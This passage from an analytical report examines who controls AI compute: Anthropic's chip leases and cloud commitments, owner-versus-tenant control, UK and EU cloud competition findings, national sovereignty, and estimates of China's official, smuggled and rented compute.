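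Epoch AI argues instead that once the two developers use most of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as chipmakers and builders add more. Investment in AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. The developers' revenue growth may slow before they reach that limit. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) notes that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year, a rate both developers have far exceeded.

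### Anthropic's TPUs

Anthropic has also ordered a gigawatt of TPUs from Broadcom for 2026, without going through Google's cloud. That is about 1.4 million H100e, more than all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

Much of the equipment in these orders will legally belong to someone else, although news reports usually call the orders purchases. Cape Fear Advisors found that a separate financing company bought chips and leases them to Anthropic. The financing company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the amount it owes each quarter instead of paying in cash.

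In Anthropic's wider programme, Anthropic Direct, partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Rent over the five-year lease totals $125.2 billion before interest.

These leases are closer to ownership than an ordinary cloud contract is. They last five years, which is probably most of a chip's useful life, and Anthropic doesn't have to go through a cloud company that has its own customers to serve. But a strict ownership count would assign the chips to the financing company, which has no AI models and only rents the chips out.

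### The case for the owner

A cloud company gets its chips back when a customer's contract ends, which matters more if the two compete. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI products, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reports. They can also learn Anthropic's compute needs from its orders, which could help them compete with it.

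Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it leaves the capacity idle, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Each payment falls due only as the supplier delivers the capacity. The total is about seven times what Anthropic would spend on all its compute in a year at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic can take new business to another supplier, but it can't save much by leaving these three.

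Fixed payments have helped Anthropic so far because its revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). If revenue fell, the same payments would quickly become a burden, and suppliers could renegotiate from a stronger position.

The large suppliers have invested in Anthropic too, but their shares give them little formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its strategic partners are the main holders of a class of stock that generally has no votes. A trust with no financial interest in the company can elect most of the directors, and the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The investors have more influence through their funding than through their votes. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, so a year of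 weak sales could also reduce the capital Anthropic receives.

### The case for the tenant

While a contract lasts, the tenant decides what the chips compute. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Anthropic was using chips that belong to Google and Amazon to develop models that compete with theirs. Who rents the chips therefore matters more than who bought them in determining who can train a frontier model this year.

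Some owners depend heavily on a few customers. Amazon built its Indiana campus for Anthropic, which Epoch AI estimates may have used 58% of all Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Amazon would lose a good deal by cutting Anthropic off, because it profits when Anthropic does well. AWS's operating margin rose by about two percentage points in one quarter, which Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) attribute mainly to customers' spending on Claude. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026, as Rijo reports in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026).

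Anthropic also has alternatives, because it has spent years building software that lets it move work among Trainium chips, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs at different suppliers. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who thinks this gives the company more room for error than a smaller laboratory would have. But the analyst warns that signed contracts are not the same as data centres with power and permits. When every supplier is short of capacity, Anthropic can't easily replace a large site, even if its software runs well on other chips.

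A successful tenant can also outbid the owner's own lab for compute. Patel estimated that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million a year per megawatt, several times what the compute cost. Although SpaceX had its own frontier lab, it rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

That deal also shows how easily an in-house laboratory can lose its compute. SpaceXAI lost the use of nearly 300,000 H100e because its parent company decided it should, whereas an outside tenant with a long contract could have objected. The table compares several arrangements.

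| Arrangement | Owner of the chips | Who chooses the work | How secure the user's access is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at SpaceX | SpaceX | Anthropic | Either side can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Anthropic at Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic | A commitment of about ten years |
| Anthropic's leased TPUs | Financing company | Anthropic | A five-year lease |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Google DeepMind, within its allocation | Google can change the allocation |
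| OpenAI's models sold by Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | OpenAI has no claim on the chips |

The tenant has the better claim to control capacity that is already running under a long contract. The owner's position is stronger when the contract can end soon or when the tenant needs more capacity. A developer whose compute needs quadruple in a year starts with only a quarter of what it will need by the end. Anthropic has already signed for much of its future capacity. Its April 2026 agreement with Amazon covers up to 5 gigawatts for more than $100 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). But Amazon still has to build that capacity, and a late delivery could slow Anthropic's growth even if all its existing chips kept running. The companies' financing partly addresses this risk. Amazon's credit line to Anthropic opens as Amazon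 meets targets for delivering compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Outsiders can compare these arrangements only where the companies disclose enough. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out the price of each group of chips, the revenue targets behind Google's funding, and the units of capacity behind Amazon's. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, reported a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai.

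## What do competition and sovereignty arguments lose by relying on revenue shares?

Competition authorities can demand figures that cloud companies leave out of their public filings. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used that power in its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), which concluded that competition was not working well. Microsoft and Amazon each had 30% to 40% of the infrastructure market in 2024, and Google had 5% to 10%. The CMA publishes ranges to protect confidential figures.

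The CMA left rented AI chips out of its infrastructure market because they do different jobs from ordinary processors and customers can't replace one with the other. It did not infer from Microsoft's and Amazon's revenue shares that they control AI compute. Some AI revenue stayed in the shares because the companies couldn't always separate it, but in its provisional report of January 2025, the CMA considered the amount small.

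According to the provisional report, a company's share of data-centre capacity "may serve as a proxy for its share of revenue". Claims about control of AI compute usually rely on the reverse inference, from revenue to capacity. For example, *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* treats a share of cloud revenue as control of the "global cloud compute market".

### Several measures of the same market

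The CMA calculated shares of revenue, of data-centre capacity in megawatts and of new customers. The table gives its ranges for 2023.

| Provider | UK infrastructure revenue | Capacity in the UK and Europe | Capacity worldwide | New UK customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 40–50% | 30–40% | 40–50% | 5–10% |
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 40–50% | 30–40% | 30–40% |
| Google | 5–10% | 10–20% | 10–20% | 0–5% |

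Amazon led in UK revenue, while Microsoft had led in European capacity since 2021. Part of the difference could come from comparing British customers with data centres across Europe. Even so, the two companies ranked differently by revenue than by capacity in a market where AI chips played little part.

Capacity shares depend heavily on which companies the total includes. The CMA counted only cloud providers that had sent it figures, and acknowledged that this slightly overstated their shares. It put Amazon's worldwide share at 40% to 50%. Amazon used totals from research firms and argued that its share was below a figure between 10% and 20%, both in Britain and worldwide. The research firms probably included data centres that belong to companies outside the cloud business, which would explain much of the gap.

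The CMA asked cloud companies for the total computing power of their AI chips in teraflops (trillions of operations per second). It also asked how much of that capacity went to their own models, their partners' models and other uses. Outsiders have to guess this division, as Epoch AI does for Google and Meta. The CMA reported that the neoclouds CoreWeave and Lambda were far behind Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but it removed the numbers. It had published ranges for revenue and megawatts, and similar ranges for AI chips would have been useful.

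The CMA's final decision called all three large companies strong suppliers of AI compute. It also found that AI had not yet changed competition much in the wider cloud market, partly because the main customers for AI chips were a few model developers. That finding relies mostly on evidence from 2023 and 2024. By early 2026, Microsoft's AI revenue equaled about a third of Azure's, though it may have included software sold outside Azure. A regulator repeating the analysis could no longer assume that AI adds little to cloud revenue.

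### The case for revenue

Revenue measures what customers choose and what they pay for it. The CMA's provisional report calls it the most direct measure of how demand is distributed, because it reflects differences in price and quality. A provider with many half-empty data centres would have a large share of capacity but little power over customers.

Revenue figures are also relatively reliable and recent. The CMA got revenue directly from eleven providers, which have audited accounts. It still had to sort services into infrastructure, platforms and finished software by hand, and to estimate the rest of the market from data sold by two research firms, Synergy Research Group and IDC, which defined the market slightly differently. But the resulting errors are much smaller than those in estimates of chip holdings. New revenue shares also come out within weeks of a quarter's end, while complete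 ownership estimates stop at the end of 2025.

A cloud provider's current revenue is an especially good guide to its future position when customers rarely leave. The CMA found that fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year, and at that rate a provider would keep at least 95% of today's customers after five years (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). Customers stay partly because providers charge egress fees for moving data out and partly because software built for one cloud needs rewriting for another, and a count of chips would reveal neither obstacle.

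A regulator can also use revenue to estimate what weak competition costs customers. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. If prices were 5% above competitive levels, the same services would have cost £10.5 billion ÷ 1.05 = £10 billion in a competitive market, so customers overpaid by £500 million. The CMA offers this calculation only as an illustration, but it needs spending data and couldn't be done with megawatts or H100e.

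The CMA based its finding of market power on more than revenue shares. Amazon and Microsoft had earned more than their cost of capital for years, new rivals faced high costs of entry, and capacity forecasts suggested that the two would keep their lead. The CMA also looked at new business, because revenue from customers who can't easily leave will hide a recent change. Microsoft won more than twice as many new British customers as Amazon in each year from 2021 to 2023, while Amazon still had more infrastructure revenue.

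Even this count could miss new AI business, because it classed anyone who had spent more than $100 with a provider in an earlier year as an existing customer. A developer that spent $200 on a trial and $10 million the next year would not count as new.

A large revenue share will become weaker evidence of a cloud provider's power over its customers if they start to leave more easily. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), Amazon and Microsoft agreed to drop egress fees for British customers who switch, and to build direct connections between their data centres. The CMA also expects AI coding agents to reduce the work of moving software between clouds. It thought it too early to tell what effect these changes would have and said it would review progress after six months.

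### What revenue hides about AI chips

When chips are scarce, the order in which buyers receive them can matter more than the price. One cloud company told the CMA that Nvidia was helping CoreWeave and Lambda enter the market by giving them preferential access to its GPUs. Press reports named both among the first cloud companies to offer Nvidia's H100 widely in 2023. A cloud company that gets new chips early can attract developers long before the revenue shows up in its market share. The provisional report also quotes a large cloud company's internal view that the scale needed for training was "out of reach for all but very few companies". We can't tell from past cloud revenue which companies those are, although profits from the older business may help pay for the chips.

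A cloud company's revenue share can also fall when it uses its control over chips to favour its own AI laboratory. Suppose a company owns 1 million H100e and takes 200,000 of them away from customers to train its own model. At $3,500 per H100e, it loses $700 million of quarterly revenue, or 0.4 percentage points of a $168 billion market. A falling share would normally suggest weaker market power, but the company owns as many chips as before and has used its control over them against its customers. A regulator would need to know how the company divided its chips between customers and its own laboratory before and after the change, which is the kind of information the CMA collected for 2023.

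In what the CMA calls a compute partnership, a developer gets discounted or preferential access to chips and gives the cloud company preferential or exclusive access to its models. Suppose two cloud companies each rent 500,000 H100e to a developer for a quarter. One charges $2 an hour for each H100e and earns $2.2 billion. The other charges $1.20 and gets the exclusive right to sell the developer's models, earning $1.3 billion in rent. The second company has 40% less revenue from the same amount of compute, but more influence over its customer.

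Cloud companies disagreed about the effect of such partnerships. One told the CMA that the partnerships would increase competition by bringing AI products to market quickly. Another warned that they could stop developers from choosing freely among clouds. A third expected close relationships to become necessary for developing the largest models, which would make it hard for smaller clouds to compete for that work. Testing these claims would require knowing the contract terms, because a large payment could come from a satisfied customer or from one with no alternative.

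The CMA lists Meta among the model developers that buy cloud services, as a customer of Amazon and Microsoft. A note elsewhere in the report says that Meta had built its own AI infrastructure, but the CMA was investigating cloud suppliers and had no reason to calculate a share for Meta, which sells no compute.

### Why two regulators singled out Amazon and Microsoft

The CMA's 2025 decision recommended considering special regulation for Amazon and Microsoft, but not for Google. In March 2026 it chose to keep negotiating with Amazon and Microsoft over their clouds and to open a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software instead.

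In June 2026 the European Commission also proposed tighter rules for Amazon and Microsoft. The EU's Digital Markets Act places extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds did not meet the law's numerical thresholds, but the Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) argues they should count as gatekeepers anyway. It cites their turnover, operational capacity, investment and locked-in customers, but gives no figures and does not mention AI chips.

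The Commission says that AI tools and partnerships have become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that Amazon and Microsoft seem to keep much of the resulting demand within their own ecosystems. Less than a year earlier, the CMA had found that AI played a limited part in customers' choice of cloud. The market may have changed that much in the meantime, or the two authorities may have weighed similar evidence differently.

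Both decisions drew complaints about Google's absence. CISPE (2025), a trade body for European cloud providers, objected that Google "still dwarfs any European provider". According to TechSpot, Microsoft complained that the Commission had overlooked the growth of Google's cloud and its Gemini models. Both have a commercial interest in seeing Google regulated, but the chip estimates give their complaint some support. Even the half of Google's fleet that serves its cloud division was about as large as Amazon's whole fleet.

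Leaving Google out makes sense if the concern is ordinary customers who can't leave their cloud provider, since far fewer of them depend on Google. But a regulator that cites AI tools and partnerships as a reason to act can't assume that the two companies with the most cloud revenue also have the strongest positions in AI.

### National dependence

The Commission also connects cloud competition to Europe's "tech sovereignty", and one of its vice-presidents, Henna Virkkunen, called cloud services "a prerequisite for AI". Europe probably does depend on American AI compute. A common sovereignty argument for this is that American companies take most of Europe's cloud revenue, but revenue alone can't establish what kind of dependence it is.

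Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025) distinguishes the country where the chips are, the nationality of the company that owns the data centre, and the nationality of the company that designed the chips. The compute's user may come from yet another country. The hypothetical examples in the table show how these can differ.

| AI chip | Location | Owner | Chip designer | User | Country whose cloud company earns revenue |
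|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft rents out an Nvidia GPU in Frankfurt to a German carmaker | Germany | US | US | Germany | US |
| OVHcloud, a French provider, rents out an Nvidia GPU in Paris to a French hospital | France | France | US | France | France |
| Google uses a TPU in Belgium for its search engine | Belgium | US | US | US | None |
| An American cloud company rents out an Nvidia GPU in Malaysia to a Chinese developer | Malaysia | US | US | China | US |

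A government can inspect a data centre on its territory and apply its laws there. It has less power over a foreign owner, and American and Chinese law can compel companies from those countries to hand over data stored abroad. The chip designer's nationality matters most when a country needs more chips, because the designer's government may restrict exports. The French hospital in the table has a local supplier but still depends on the United States for new GPUs.

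Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu studied these questions by counting cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, and 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training. The study described European providers as minor players worldwide with a "non-negligible role in their region".

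A count of regions can show where customers can rent AI chips, but not how much compute a country has, because every region counts the same regardless of size. A country with five regions of 2,000 GPUs each has five times as many regions as a country with a single region of 100,000 GPUs, but only a tenth as many GPUs. ITPro's summary that most countries still lack AI capabilities also goes too far, because a country without one of these regions may have private or public computers of its own, and its companies can rent abroad.

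The study covers nine public cloud companies, which it says represent about 70% of the world market. Their share of the world's AI compute was probably lower, though readers could again mistake one share for the other. Amazon, Microsoft and Google owned 55% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding everything that Chinese companies had officially bought brings the figure to 60%, and European providers would add little.

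The consultancy Deloitte cites the study to claim that American and Chinese companies manage 90% of all AI compute. The study covers only nine companies' cloud regions, so it can't support a claim about all AI compute, although the number may be close. On Epoch AI's estimates, the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI owned 78%, and Chinese companies 5%. For the total to reach 90%, other American companies would have to own about 1.3 million of the 3.3 million H100e that Epoch AI hasn't assigned to a named owner, which is plausible. But combining the two countries hides how unequal they are, since the named American companies owned about 15 times as much compute as all Chinese companies had officially purchased.

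Location and ownership also matter less when customers can easily buy from abroad. The World Bank calls compute "highly tradable across borders" and advises governments to weigh the costs of domestic data centres against the benefits. Amazon told the CMA that many of its British customers used data centres outside Britain. Other customers were less free to do so, and a few large ones said they needed data centres in the country. Tradability helps a country that wants cheap access in normal times, but a country worried about losing access in a crisis would care more about the compute it has at home and who can switch it off.

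Governments are already paying for more local capacity. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects to strengthen a country's own AI capabilities, and says buyers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK account for most of this business. These projects made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the buyers paid the average price for compute, they got up to 1.5 million H100e, more than Chinese companies' entire official stock.

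Companies own most of these projects, so the "sovereign" label doesn't guarantee national control. A neocloud based in Europe could count as sovereign and still rent all its compute to Microsoft. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI also sell sovereignty products. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these can increase domestic control over computing and data but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers instead of ending it.

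### China

Chinese companies' share of world cloud revenue was about twice their official share of AI compute at the end of 2025. That revenue comes mostly from China. Alibaba, the largest Chinese provider, has most of its data centres there, and none of the British customers that the CMA asked considered it a suitable alternative to their main provider. China's share of world revenue therefore shows that it has a large cloud market supplied by its own companies, but is little evidence of its power elsewhere.

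China's official compute came to about 1.05 million H100e. Nvidia supplied roughly 0.4 million of that, so the other 0.65 million or so must have come from Huawei, with a small amount from AMD. Huawei became China's largest source of AI compute in 2025, after tighter American export controls interrupted Nvidia's official sales. That ranking uses the chips' rated speed, and Epoch AI warns that real performance may differ. If the Huawei and AMD chips delivered only half their rated performance, China's official share would fall to less than 4%.

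Smuggling could raise estimates of China's compute much more. Epoch AI estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China, so the country may have obtained more Nvidia compute illegally in 2024 and 2025 than it had bought officially since 2022. Nvidia had already recorded these chips as sales to other buyers, probably server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies, so counting them as Chinese moves them out of the "everyone else" category and leaves the world total unchanged.

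The evidence for smuggling consists of separate cases and rough estimates. Grunewald and Fist estimated that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China illegally in 2024. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending China at least $500 million worth of Nvidia servers, and possibly $2.5 billion. At $50,000 per GPU, the larger sum would buy 50,000 GPUs, or about 125,000 H100 equivalents if all of them were Nvidia's newest models. That is less than half of Epoch AI's lowest estimate for the two years, so even that estimate can be right only if much more was smuggled in other cases.

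Chinese companies can also rent American chips in data centres abroad, which US export controls still allowed in early 2026. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is one of Oracle's AI cloud customers. Its payments add to Oracle's cloud revenue, and the chips it rents count as Oracle's compute, so this capacity counts as American under both measures even though a Chinese company decides what to run on it.

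| What the figure counts at the end of 2025 | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|
| Cloud revenue of six large Chinese companies | about 11% |
| AI compute bought through official channels | just over 5% |
| Official purchases and smuggled chips | 7% to 13% |
| Official purchases, smuggled chips and compute rented abroad | unknown, but higher |

Epoch AI has no total for the compute that Chinese companies rent offshore. Every 200,000 H100e rented would add one percentage point to the share of compute they can use. If ByteDance rented a fifth of Oracle's fleet, that contract alone would add about a point.

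The official figure is therefore a poor test of whether export controls limit China's access to AI compute, because it leaves out smuggled chips and legal offshore rental. China has less control over the rented compute. The United States could ban offshore rental, and American owners could then end the contracts and keep the chips, but it can't easily recover smuggled GPUs that are already running in Chinese data centres. Total compute, including smuggled and rented chips, is the best estimate of what Chinese developers can use now, while the chips inside China are a better guide to what they could still use after a ban.

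### Which measure suits which question

| Policy question | Most suitable measure | What is available |
|---|---|---|
| Can a cloud company overcharge ordinary business customers? | Its share of revenue in their region, with profits and switching rates | The CMA's findings for Britain |
| Which cloud company is gaining ground? | Shares of revenue growth and of spending by new customers | Partial figures from the CMA, and growth calculated from Synergy's shares |
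| Where can a developer without chips rent them? | Merchant compute, plus capacity that providers lease and rent out again | No regular figures |
| Does a cloud company favour its own AI laboratory? | How it divides its AI chips among its own models, partners and other customers, tracked over time | The CMA collected figures for 2023 but did not publish them |
| Who is receiving scarce new chips? | Quarterly deliveries by buyer | Epoch AI's estimates, complete to the end of 2025 |
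| Who can train a frontier model this year? | Used compute, especially at large connected sites | Epoch AI's estimates for five American developers |
| How much could a country keep running if it lost access to foreign data centres? | Operational compute on its territory, by owner | Counts of cloud regions, and partial site data |
| Which governments have legal power over the companies that run the compute? | Owned compute by the owner's nationality | Good estimates for large American companies and a total for China |
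| How much AI compute can Chinese companies use despite export controls? | Official purchases, smuggled chips and offshore rental together | A wide range for smuggling, and nothing reliable for rental |
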